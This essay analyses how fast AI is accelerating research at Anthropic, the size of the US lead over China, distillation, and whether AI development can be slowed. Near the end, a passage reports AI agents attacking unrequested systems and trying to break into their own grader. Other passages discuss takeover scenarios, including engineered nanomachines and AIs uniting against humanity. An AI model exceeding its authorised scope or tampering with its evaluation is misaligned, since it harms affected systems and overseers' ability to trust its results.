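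Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much the eightfold rise in code increased research output. He argued that, on standard economic assumptions, a researcher's total output must have more than doubled. He assumed that each line is as useful and concise as the lines people wrote before 2025. Other METR staff disagree with him.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, writing and thinking. The article considers that very unlikely.

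METR's own survey, which asked about the value of people's work instead of its amount, produced lower numbers. Respondents put the multiple at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR noted that its own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged themselves. In May 2026 METR also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, saying its small sample and the framing of its questions made it poor evidence.

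### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence about a whole laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data, including test results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. It looked at how fast the models were improving, so it did not have to rely on people's opinions of their own productivity.

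The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained on a combined index of benchmarks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

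Other causes had seemed plausible earlier in the year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic might simply have been catching up with its rivals, or might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount. METR had the data to check the second idea, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it had lasted so long. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

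The estimate still has weaknesses. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment, especially on the 80 per cent. METR relies on AI companies for access but takes no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

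Anthropic's public estimate had been lower, with its August risk report saying that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters because Anthropic had promised stronger precautions once AI doubled its rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

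METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for experiments that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This is evidence against the most pessimistic estimates of σ, at least while Anthropic keeps adding chips. It is weaker evidence about a world with a fixed number of chips, which the software models describe. METR also said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and it was not confident in its conclusion.

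A doubled pace does not by itself show that *r* is above 1. Any good new tool would speed up research once, even if every later improvement were harder to find. To detect a self-reinforcing loop, METR would have to repeat the measurement as the models improve and check whether the multiple keeps rising after accounting for extra staff and chips. People also still run the process. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes mostly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully independent work by AI would soon matter more.

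### Why the numbers disagree

| Measurement | Period | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' speed of work with AI, METR's first trial | February to June 2025 | 0.84 |
| Staff estimate of their own output, Anthropic poll | March 2026 | 4 |
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Staff estimate with the newest internal model | October 2026 | 12 |
| Anthropic's progress on benchmarks | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9 |

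The results differ partly because they come from different dates. METR's developers used the tools of early 2025, when AI could write only a small part of a large program unaided. By October 2026, Anthropic's staff had an unreleased model.

The measurements also differ in which work they count. The trial timed tasks that developers would have done anyway, in code they already knew well, where AI could help least. A staff estimate can include work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they saved Anthropic that time only if it would otherwise have assigned someone to make them.

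The benchmark figure is lower because it includes the effect of bottlenecks. An engineer who writes code eight times faster still has to wait for reviewers and for chips to run the experiment. METR treated the answer of 12 as very weak evidence, both for this reason and because staff had given it with little thought in an informal poll.

Results on single tasks can be larger still. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a speed-up in real training.

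Choosing what to try next has improved less. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked its models for the next step. A version of Claude, acting as judge, preferred Mythos Preview's choice 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic's September figure for the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads" was 26 per cent, far below Claude's share of the code (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

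### The forecast in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. For each stage, *AI 2027* gives an estimate of how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
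|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times |
| End of 2026 | 2 times |
| January 2027 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | 4 times |
| September 2027 | 50 times |

The scenario accounts for bottlenecks. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at research than any person, and each copy thinks about 50 times faster than people do. The company's progress still speeds up only 50-fold, because it lacks the computing power to test all its ideas.

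For most of 2026, the AI 2027 forecast looked too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put quantitative progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, but the speed-up of research at only 17 per cent. In a reply published by Second Thoughts, a member of the group said the lower figure was mostly due to a revised estimate of the starting point. The scenario was written before METR's first trial came out, and the group now thinks it overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. It believes AI reached roughly that level of help only in late 2025.

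The forecasts then moved closer again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later update in 2026 estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

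METR's November report then suggested that the scenario's pace of research had not been too fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

The two multiples measure different things. METR compared Anthropic's total progress with its own past, while the scenario compares algorithmic progress with and without AI at the same moment. If Anthropic's pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, its pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes it about 1.7 times faster. But some of the total progress comes from larger training runs, whose growth did not accelerate. If these supplied half of the earlier progress and still supply the same amount, algorithmic progress is now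 1.5 and would be 0.7 without AI, so the multiple is about 2.1.

Both results are close to the doubling the scenario gives for the end of 2026, so Anthropic seems to be roughly on the scenario's schedule, not months ahead of it. The scenario's next increases are much larger. A measurement still near 2 in March 2027 would count against the scenario, and one near 4 would be strong evidence that AI research is speeding itself up.

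## Does the first to build it keep control of the future?

If AI research speeds itself up, the first laboratory to reach that point will pull away from the others. Multiplying its lead in years by the progress multiple gives the number of years it would have needed to advance as far without the AI.

If an AI thinks 50 times faster than people and thinking makes up 90 per cent of the work, its progress multiple is 8.5. A six-month lead would then equal 51 months of progress at human speed, or a little over four years. For the same lead to equal Harris's 500,000 years, the multiple would have to be a million.

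| Lead | Multiple of 2 | Multiple of 8.5 | Multiple of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 17 months | 8 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 4 years | 25 years |
| 12 months | 2 years | 8.5 years | 50 years |

The multiple is a larger source of doubt than the size of the American lead over China. The multiples in the table differ 25-fold, from METR's measurement of close to 2 at Anthropic to the 50 that *AI 2027* forecasts for algorithmic progress in September 2027. Most estimates of the lead lie between two months and a year, a sixfold range.

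Because of Amdahl's law, the speed of thought matters least. Raising it from 50 to a million times human speed would make the six-month lead worth only five years, whereas keeping it at 50 times and raising the share of the work that is thinking from 90 to 99 per cent would make the lead worth 17.

A forecaster should also use the average multiple over the whole lead, because the multiple is unlikely to reach its full value on the first day. If it climbs steadily from 2 to 8.5 over the six months, it averages 5.25, and the lead amounts to 2.6 years.

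### The follower speeds up too

Like the two walkers, the leader and the follower stay the same time apart. If the leader gets an AI with a multiple of 8.5 on 1 January and the follower gets it on 1 July, the lead grows from six months of ordinary progress to 51 months, and then stops growing.

If the technology has a limit, the leader slows down first and the gap in capability shrinks. If each improvement speeds up the next, the leader always improves faster than the follower, so the gap keeps growing even though the follower stays six months behind. The second case better supports the race argument, because a six-month-old defence might be useless against the leader's newest weapon.

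Even then, the leader has to do something during the gap that the follower cannot undo, such as disabling the follower's data centres or taking control of the chips it needs. The leader's government has six calendar months to decide on, prepare and carry out such a step, and its ministers and generals think no faster than before.

### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a sceptical essay from 2018, summarises his argument that if an AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or hours, no institution would have time to react. The AI would then have technology and resources so superior that nobody could displace it. Bostrom also argued that rival projects usually finish months or years apart, so if the transition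 took days, the first project would complete it before the second began its own.

On present evidence, the transition is slower than that. Anthropic's pace took about a year to double, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China. *AI 2027* has the speed-up rising from 4 times to 50 times in six months, which is about as long as the lead. A follower would then start to accelerate just as the leader reached 50, so Bostrom's comparison would no longer clearly favour a single winner.

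The essay argues that Bostrom's case for a fast transition is circular, because each of his arguments assumes that some important part of the transition is fast. For example, he suggests that an AI might improve abruptly when its developers moved it to much more powerful hardware. The essay replies that developers with a promising AI would already be using nearly all the hardware they could get. It adds that even a superintelligence that appeared overnight would need prototypes, factories and raw materials before it could overpower anyone.

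A reader of the essay answered with a scenario from Yudkowsky, in which an AI emails a DNA sequence to a commercial laboratory and receives proteins that assemble themselves into tiny machines. The reader estimated that if these machines doubled every 100 seconds, they could build a million nuclear missiles in about two hours. A second reader calculated that seawater contains so little uranium that the missiles would require about half the water in the Mediterranean. The first reader accepted the point about uranium but said that an AI could threaten the world with engineered viruses instead.

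Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to defeat them. If, as the essay assumes, training the first human-level AI takes far more computing power than running it, the company that trained it could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces. But the essay is about AIs that unite against humanity. It accepts that a balance of power between companies and governments is a reasonable objection to many other fears about military technology, and the race argument rests on one of those fears.

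A modest advantage has sometimes been enough in war. At Königgrätz in 1866, Prussian soldiers had breech-loading rifles that fired several times as fast as the Austrians' muzzle-loaders. Both armies had known about the rifle for years. Austria lost about 44,000 men, half of them taken prisoner, while Prussia lost about 9,000. Austria accepted peace terms within the month. Historians also credit Prussian planning and training for the victory. The rifle gave Prussia an advantage for only about four years, but Prussia used it against Austria in that time. By 1870 France had a better rifle, with about twice the range, and still lost to Prussia, which had better artillery and mobilised faster.

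### Stealth bombers, atomic bombs and shared markets

Scott Alexander's "Most Technologies Aren't Races", on Astral Codex Ten, accepts that a few military technologies were races. A country either has an atomic bomb or doesn't, he argues, because nobody can build a slightly worse one that destroys half a city. When America built stealth bombers, its rivals' planes were only somewhat easier to detect. Alexander thinks AI is like the stealth bomber, so a country two years behind has worse AI rather than none.

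His exception is an AI that improves itself overnight. He argues that nobody would control such an AI, because its developers would have no chance to correct one version before a vastly more powerful one replaced it. The race would therefore matter most in the case where the winner was least likely to keep control.

A lead could matter even if general ability improves gradually, because success at a particular task can arrive all at once. A model either finds a working attack on a cipher or it doesn't, as the two years of failed attempts on HAWK showed. Four years of extra progress in codebreaking might matter a great deal to a country whose rival had none. Alexander also thinks a lead has some value. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he wants America to keep its advantage in computing power, guard its secrets and compete hard on applications.

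The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, expects several companies to reach about the same level, cut their prices and share the market. He reasons that companies training similar models on similar data have no lasting way to keep competitors out. This argument doesn't depend on his doubts about how capable the models can become.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, is good evidence for Marcus's view. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it performed near the frontier, cost 40 per cent less and let customers run it on their own computers, which put pressure on American prices. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98 per cent of customers, a difference of 1 or 2 per cent isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. An intelligence agency may well be among the other 2 per cent, so a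 shared market doesn't guarantee a balance of power.

### How large the leads are now

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that he admitted Anthropic probably gave up much of a "several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

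The usual way to measure how far China trails the US is to ask how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is today. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale and adjusts for their difficulty. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, puts the gap at six and a half months.

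Estimates of how far a Chinese model trails the US frontier can vary severalfold with the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) measured Kimi K3 in two ways within days of its announcement. The model was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the frontier on Artificial Analysis' index, where agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the weight. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, based on preliminary results. Kimi K3 did well at programming, but it trailed a seven-month-old American model on a set of hard mathematics problems.

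The gap is larger still when measured by how long China will take to match today's best American model. From past trends, scaling01 estimated that Chinese companies would need about 8.6 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which came out in April. This figure fits the definition of a lead, but it is a forecast. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* would add about two months to Epoch's figure because American companies hold their best models longer before release.

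Some of the smallest gaps are differences in test scores, not in time. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 per cent. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the lead at about 3 per cent. A 2.7 per cent lead is almost 11 months of progress if the best models gain 3 per cent a year on a test, but about one month if they gain 30 per cent. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts the gap at two to three months without explaining how anyone measured it.

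Analysts also compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 tests to measure the time between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open model doing the same. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, or on similar ones, which would understate the public gap. Outside companies also often host the open models for the private tests, and if they run them badly, the results will overstate the private gap.

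Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, but by six to seven months in hacking ability. The four-month lag corresponds to eight points on Epoch's index. Epoch also reports that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, eight points would take almost seven months. The same index can therefore give a lag of four months or almost seven, depending on how the analyst converts points into time.

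The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how far open models lag behind proprietary ones on the day each open model comes out. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that he usually finds a lag of two to six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open model had done better by 3 December, 93 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score.

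| Comparison | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei's judgment, in StanislavKrym |
| China and the US | 2 to 3 months | No method given, The Cipher Brief |
| China and the US, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Artificial Analysis' index, looking back, scaling01 |
| China and the US, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Epoch's index, looking back, scaling01 |
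| China and the US, since 2023 | 7 months on average | Epoch's index, looking back, Epoch AI |
| China and the US, from April 2026 | 8.6 to 11 months | Epoch's index, looking forward, scaling01 |
| Open and closed models | 2 to 6 months | Lag on the day of release, HeadTopics |
| Open and closed models | 8 to 10 months | Private tests, *How far behind are open models* |

A reasonable central estimate of the American lead over China is six to nine months. At Anthropic's current multiple of about 2, that lead equals 12 to 18 months of ordinary progress. The lead may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that it could reach nine months as Chinese companies lose access to American chips and models.

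### Copying, theft and distillation

A follower can move faster than the leader did because the leader has already shown what works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, although little information was public. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where the rider behind saves energy by staying in the leader's slipstream.

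One form of drafting is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of doing this. According to ChinaTalk, it attributed about 13 million exchanges with its models to MiniMax in February 2026, and 151 million to Alibaba in September. Some of China's leading laboratories dispute how much distillation has helped them.

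ChinaTalk also describes an estimate by the think tank IFP of how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation closes about six and a half months of that gap. There is little evidence for the six-and-a-half-month figure, but it would explain why the measured gap is only about half the 13 months expected from the difference in computing power.

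Companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning from customers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Programming is harder to protect, because a model working on a customer's computer has to reveal which files it edits and which tests it runs. A rival can learn from those actions without seeing the reasoning.

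A leader can stop distillation by keeping its best model for its own research. Its lead could then grow towards IFP's 13 months just as the progress multiple was rising. But theft would become more tempting. A model's parameters are a computer file, and a spy who copied it would immediately give the follower the leader's current model, although the follower would still need chips to run it. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its parameters.

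### Four years alone with the atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The lead lasted four years and six weeks, which is about what a six-month lead in AI would equal at a speed multiple of 8.5.

Japan surrendered within days of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though historians disagree about how much this was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet declaration of war. The bomb may also have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe while America cut its armed forces from 12 million to about 1.5 million. Nobody can prove this, because we don't know whether Stalin would otherwise have attacked.

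The nuclear monopoly did not give America control of world politics. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June Stalin blockaded West Berlin, and the Western allies saved it by flying in food and coal. Mao's forces had nearly won the Chinese civil war by the time the monopoly ended. Above all, America did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

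One reason is that America had few bombs: nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. These could have killed enormous numbers of people but probably could not have defeated the Soviet army. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war, although a few people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for instance, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

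America also overestimated its lead. In 1949 its intelligence officials thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. They did not know how much the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. America tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design three years later, so America's head start with the first weapon had not lengthened its lead with the second.

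The comparison between the nuclear bomb and AI has limits. A commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who says the bomb was such a sudden advance because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical explosives and a chain reaction works only above a minimum size. He knows of few other technologies that arrived without weaker versions first.

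Other differences favour an AI leader. Unlike an atomic bomb, AI can help to design a better version of itself. America needed years to produce enough plutonium for a large arsenal, but a company with spare chips can run another thousand copies of a model the same day. A government might also be more willing to use AI than an atomic bomb, because disabling a rival's computers might kill nobody. But an AI leader might have six months to decide what to do with its monopoly, compared with the four years America had.

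### What "owning the future" would take

Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better model would turn into military domination, and why people treat such a model as more important than factories, energy, alliances and logistics. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

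One way to test the argument is to list what the leader would have to do before the follower caught up, and how long each step would take. An obvious first step is putting the new model into service. According to The Cipher Brief, the American military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model. At that pace, a six-month lead would end before the armed forces had used the model that created it. Kyle Chan testified to Congress in April 2026 that Chinese models were several months or more behind, but that China had national programmes to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and government services.

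A leader also needs industry to turn designs into drones, ships or medicines. China installs 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, according to The Cipher Brief. Qian argues that people exaggerate such strengths, since abundant electricity, for example, can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. That is a good reply to the claim that China will soon lead in AI models, but an American company that designs a new weapon still needs somewhere to build it in quantity.

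The leader would have to protect its model from thieves and its data centres from attack. Schmidt warned that a rival that expected to lose for good might bomb the data centres. The leader would also have to control the AI itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

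A leader could spend its lead on making the AI safe, as Aschenbrenner proposes. At a multiple of 8.5, six months would provide about four years' worth of safety research, if AI sped up that work as much as other work. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years of slower development, even with AI's help, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. The leader would also be relying on safety research done by the same AI it didn't yet know how to trust.

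## Can AI development be stopped or slowed?

Lifland thinks safety research needs years of slower development, which is possible only if somebody can slow AI down. Accelerationists want faster AI development, and many say nobody could stop it anyway. If nobody can, a country can only choose between building the technology itself and letting a rival build it.

### The case that nobody can stop it

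Vinge (1993) made an early version of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote that if superhuman machines are possible, people will build them, even if every government understands the threat and fears it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Marc Andreessen gave a second reason AI would be hard to stop in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). An atomic bomb requires plutonium, which is hard to get, but AI consists of mathematics and code that anyone can learn from free courses and published papers. He thought a government could stop it spreading only by policing computers so harshly that it would destroy the free society it was trying to protect.

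*The future of AI is already written* (2025) makes the most sweeping case that AI development can't be stopped. It was published by Mechanize, a company that Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett founded and that aims to automate all work. The paper argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, because physics and economics determine what is worth building. Its evidence includes inventions that several people made independently, such as the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the same day in 1876.

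The argument therefore rests on competition, the spread of knowledge, and the size of the gains. Each point is partly true. But the telephone example shows only that if Bell had given up, someone else would have invented the telephone at about the same time. Nobody was trying to hold back both Bell and Gray, so it doesn't show what would have happened under a rule that applied to everyone.

### Is faster also better?

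Accelerationists also claim that delay does harm. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) says that slowing AI will cause deaths, which it compares to murder. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is unstoppable, because delay can cause deaths only if delay is possible.

Barnett makes the more careful case against halting AI development. He expects AI to bring faster medical progress and much greater wealth to billions of people alive today, and he thinks the risk of human extinction is very low. He also argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, so halting AI development would mostly stop people from learning how to make it safe. One reader replied that people find it harder to adapt when change is very quick, so this argument supports gradual progress rather than acceleration.

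Barnett would clearly accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. This follows from comparing the about 62 million people who die each year with the 80 million expected deaths that one percentage point of extinction risk represents in a world of eight billion.

| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Cut in extinction risk | Expected deaths avoided |
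|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62 million | 10 points | 800 million |
| 10 years | 620 million | 1 point | 80 million |

On these figures, a one-year delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. The true threshold is lower, because the calculation assumes that AI would otherwise prevent every death from the first day. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whose interests Barnett thinks nobody can predict well enough to count.

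The disagreement is about how much safer a year of delay would make the world. Barnett thinks it would make hardly any difference. According to The Indian Express, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that "an extra year or two" spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk, but neither man has a measurement to support his view.

### What exactly is impossible?

When someone says that AI cannot be stopped, the most useful reply is to ask exactly what they think cannot be done. Stopping AI development permanently is much harder than delaying it for a year, and evidence that a permanent stop is impossible may have no bearing on whether a delay is possible.

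| Goal | What would make it impossible |
|---|---|
| Stop AI for ever | Sooner or later, some group will have the means to build it and escape notice |
| Stop it for ten years | A determined rival could finish within ten years despite inspections and a shortage of chips |
| Slow it by one year | Developers would make up the lost time almost at once |
| Change the order of inventions | Nobody can move people and money from dangerous work to safer work, or the two are the same work |

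In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who founded the research group AI Impacts, says people often treat any force that isn't zero as if it were unlimited. They count a delay that cannot last for ever as no delay, and call a rule worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects. She takes no firm position on whether slowing AI would be wise, but thinks it deserves as much effort as the very ambitious attempts to make superintelligence safe.

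She also lists ways to slow AI that are more ordinary than a world treaty. Researchers can decline to work on the riskiest systems, and funders can move money elsewhere. Laboratories can publish less, or agree in advance on what they would do if a model showed a particular danger. Governments can restrict the supply of chips.

Barnett is sceptical about changing the order of inventions. He thinks AI agents that can do many kinds of work are both the most useful and the most dangerous systems, so developers cannot remove the danger without losing the benefit. His argument is less convincing for work that only makes AI safer, such as better security for a model's parameters. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to alignment and security, and plans to move more than 100 others, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

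### Technologies that people held back

Grace lists valuable technologies that advanced far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Other countries were free to develop a vaccine in those decades, but none brought one to market.

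Genetically modifying humans is another of her examples. It might make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued it, even without a formal agreement not to. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

Grace also argues that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illnesses were then killing about 300,000 Americans a year. However, penicillin was delayed by neglect rather than restraint, and AI is not being neglected.

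Mechanize replies to lists of this kind that the technologies people gave up offered modest gains or had good substitutes. A country without nuclear power can burn gas, for example. The real test is a technology with an overwhelming advantage, and Mechanize points out that several countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to prevent it. Timing also matters, because a country that edited its citizens' genes would wait decades for any benefit, whereas an AI company can sell a better model the same month.

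The nuclear example is more mixed than Mechanize suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled the six weapons it had built. Governments failed to prevent the invention of nuclear weapons but greatly limited their spread. They could do this even though the knowledge was widely available, because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make in secret.

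### A pause that held

In 1973 biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried they might create a dangerous germ by accident. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from tumour viruses.

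The pause lasted until February 1975, and Berg later wrote that scientists had observed it universally. That month, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier work and deferred a few experiments. The American government adopted detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the dangers began to seem smaller.

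The pause did little lasting damage to the field. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened in 1976, and its scientists helped produce human insulin in bacteria in 1978.

This restraint was easier than it would be in AI because few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public grants, and there was almost no industry yet. The pause also covered only some experiments and lasted only seven months. It is good evidence that competitive scientists can agree to delay dangerous work, but it doesn't show that companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake could stop for ten years.

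### A treaty that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. The United States had already given up its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many at supposedly civilian research institutes.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes germ weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines.

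The Soviet programme supports the accelerationist view that a rival may cheat. But cheating didn't give the Soviet Union control over anyone. The United States kept its nuclear weapons, so it could give up one kind of weapon without depending on Soviet honesty. A country that slowed its AI development might have no such substitute, so it would need a better way to detect cheating.

### Why chips are easier to watch than code

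Andreessen is right that nobody can keep mathematics secret for long, but a frontier model also requires a great many advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Anyone trying to control the supply can therefore concentrate on a handful of factories.

The data centres are also hard to hide. A hundred thousand H100 chips use 70 megawatts, as much as nearly 60,000 American homes, not counting cooling. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. An agreement could cap the number of calculations in a training run, and inspectors could enforce the cap by registering chips and checking what their owners do with them. Ordinary software can't be controlled this way because a programmer can write it on a laptop.

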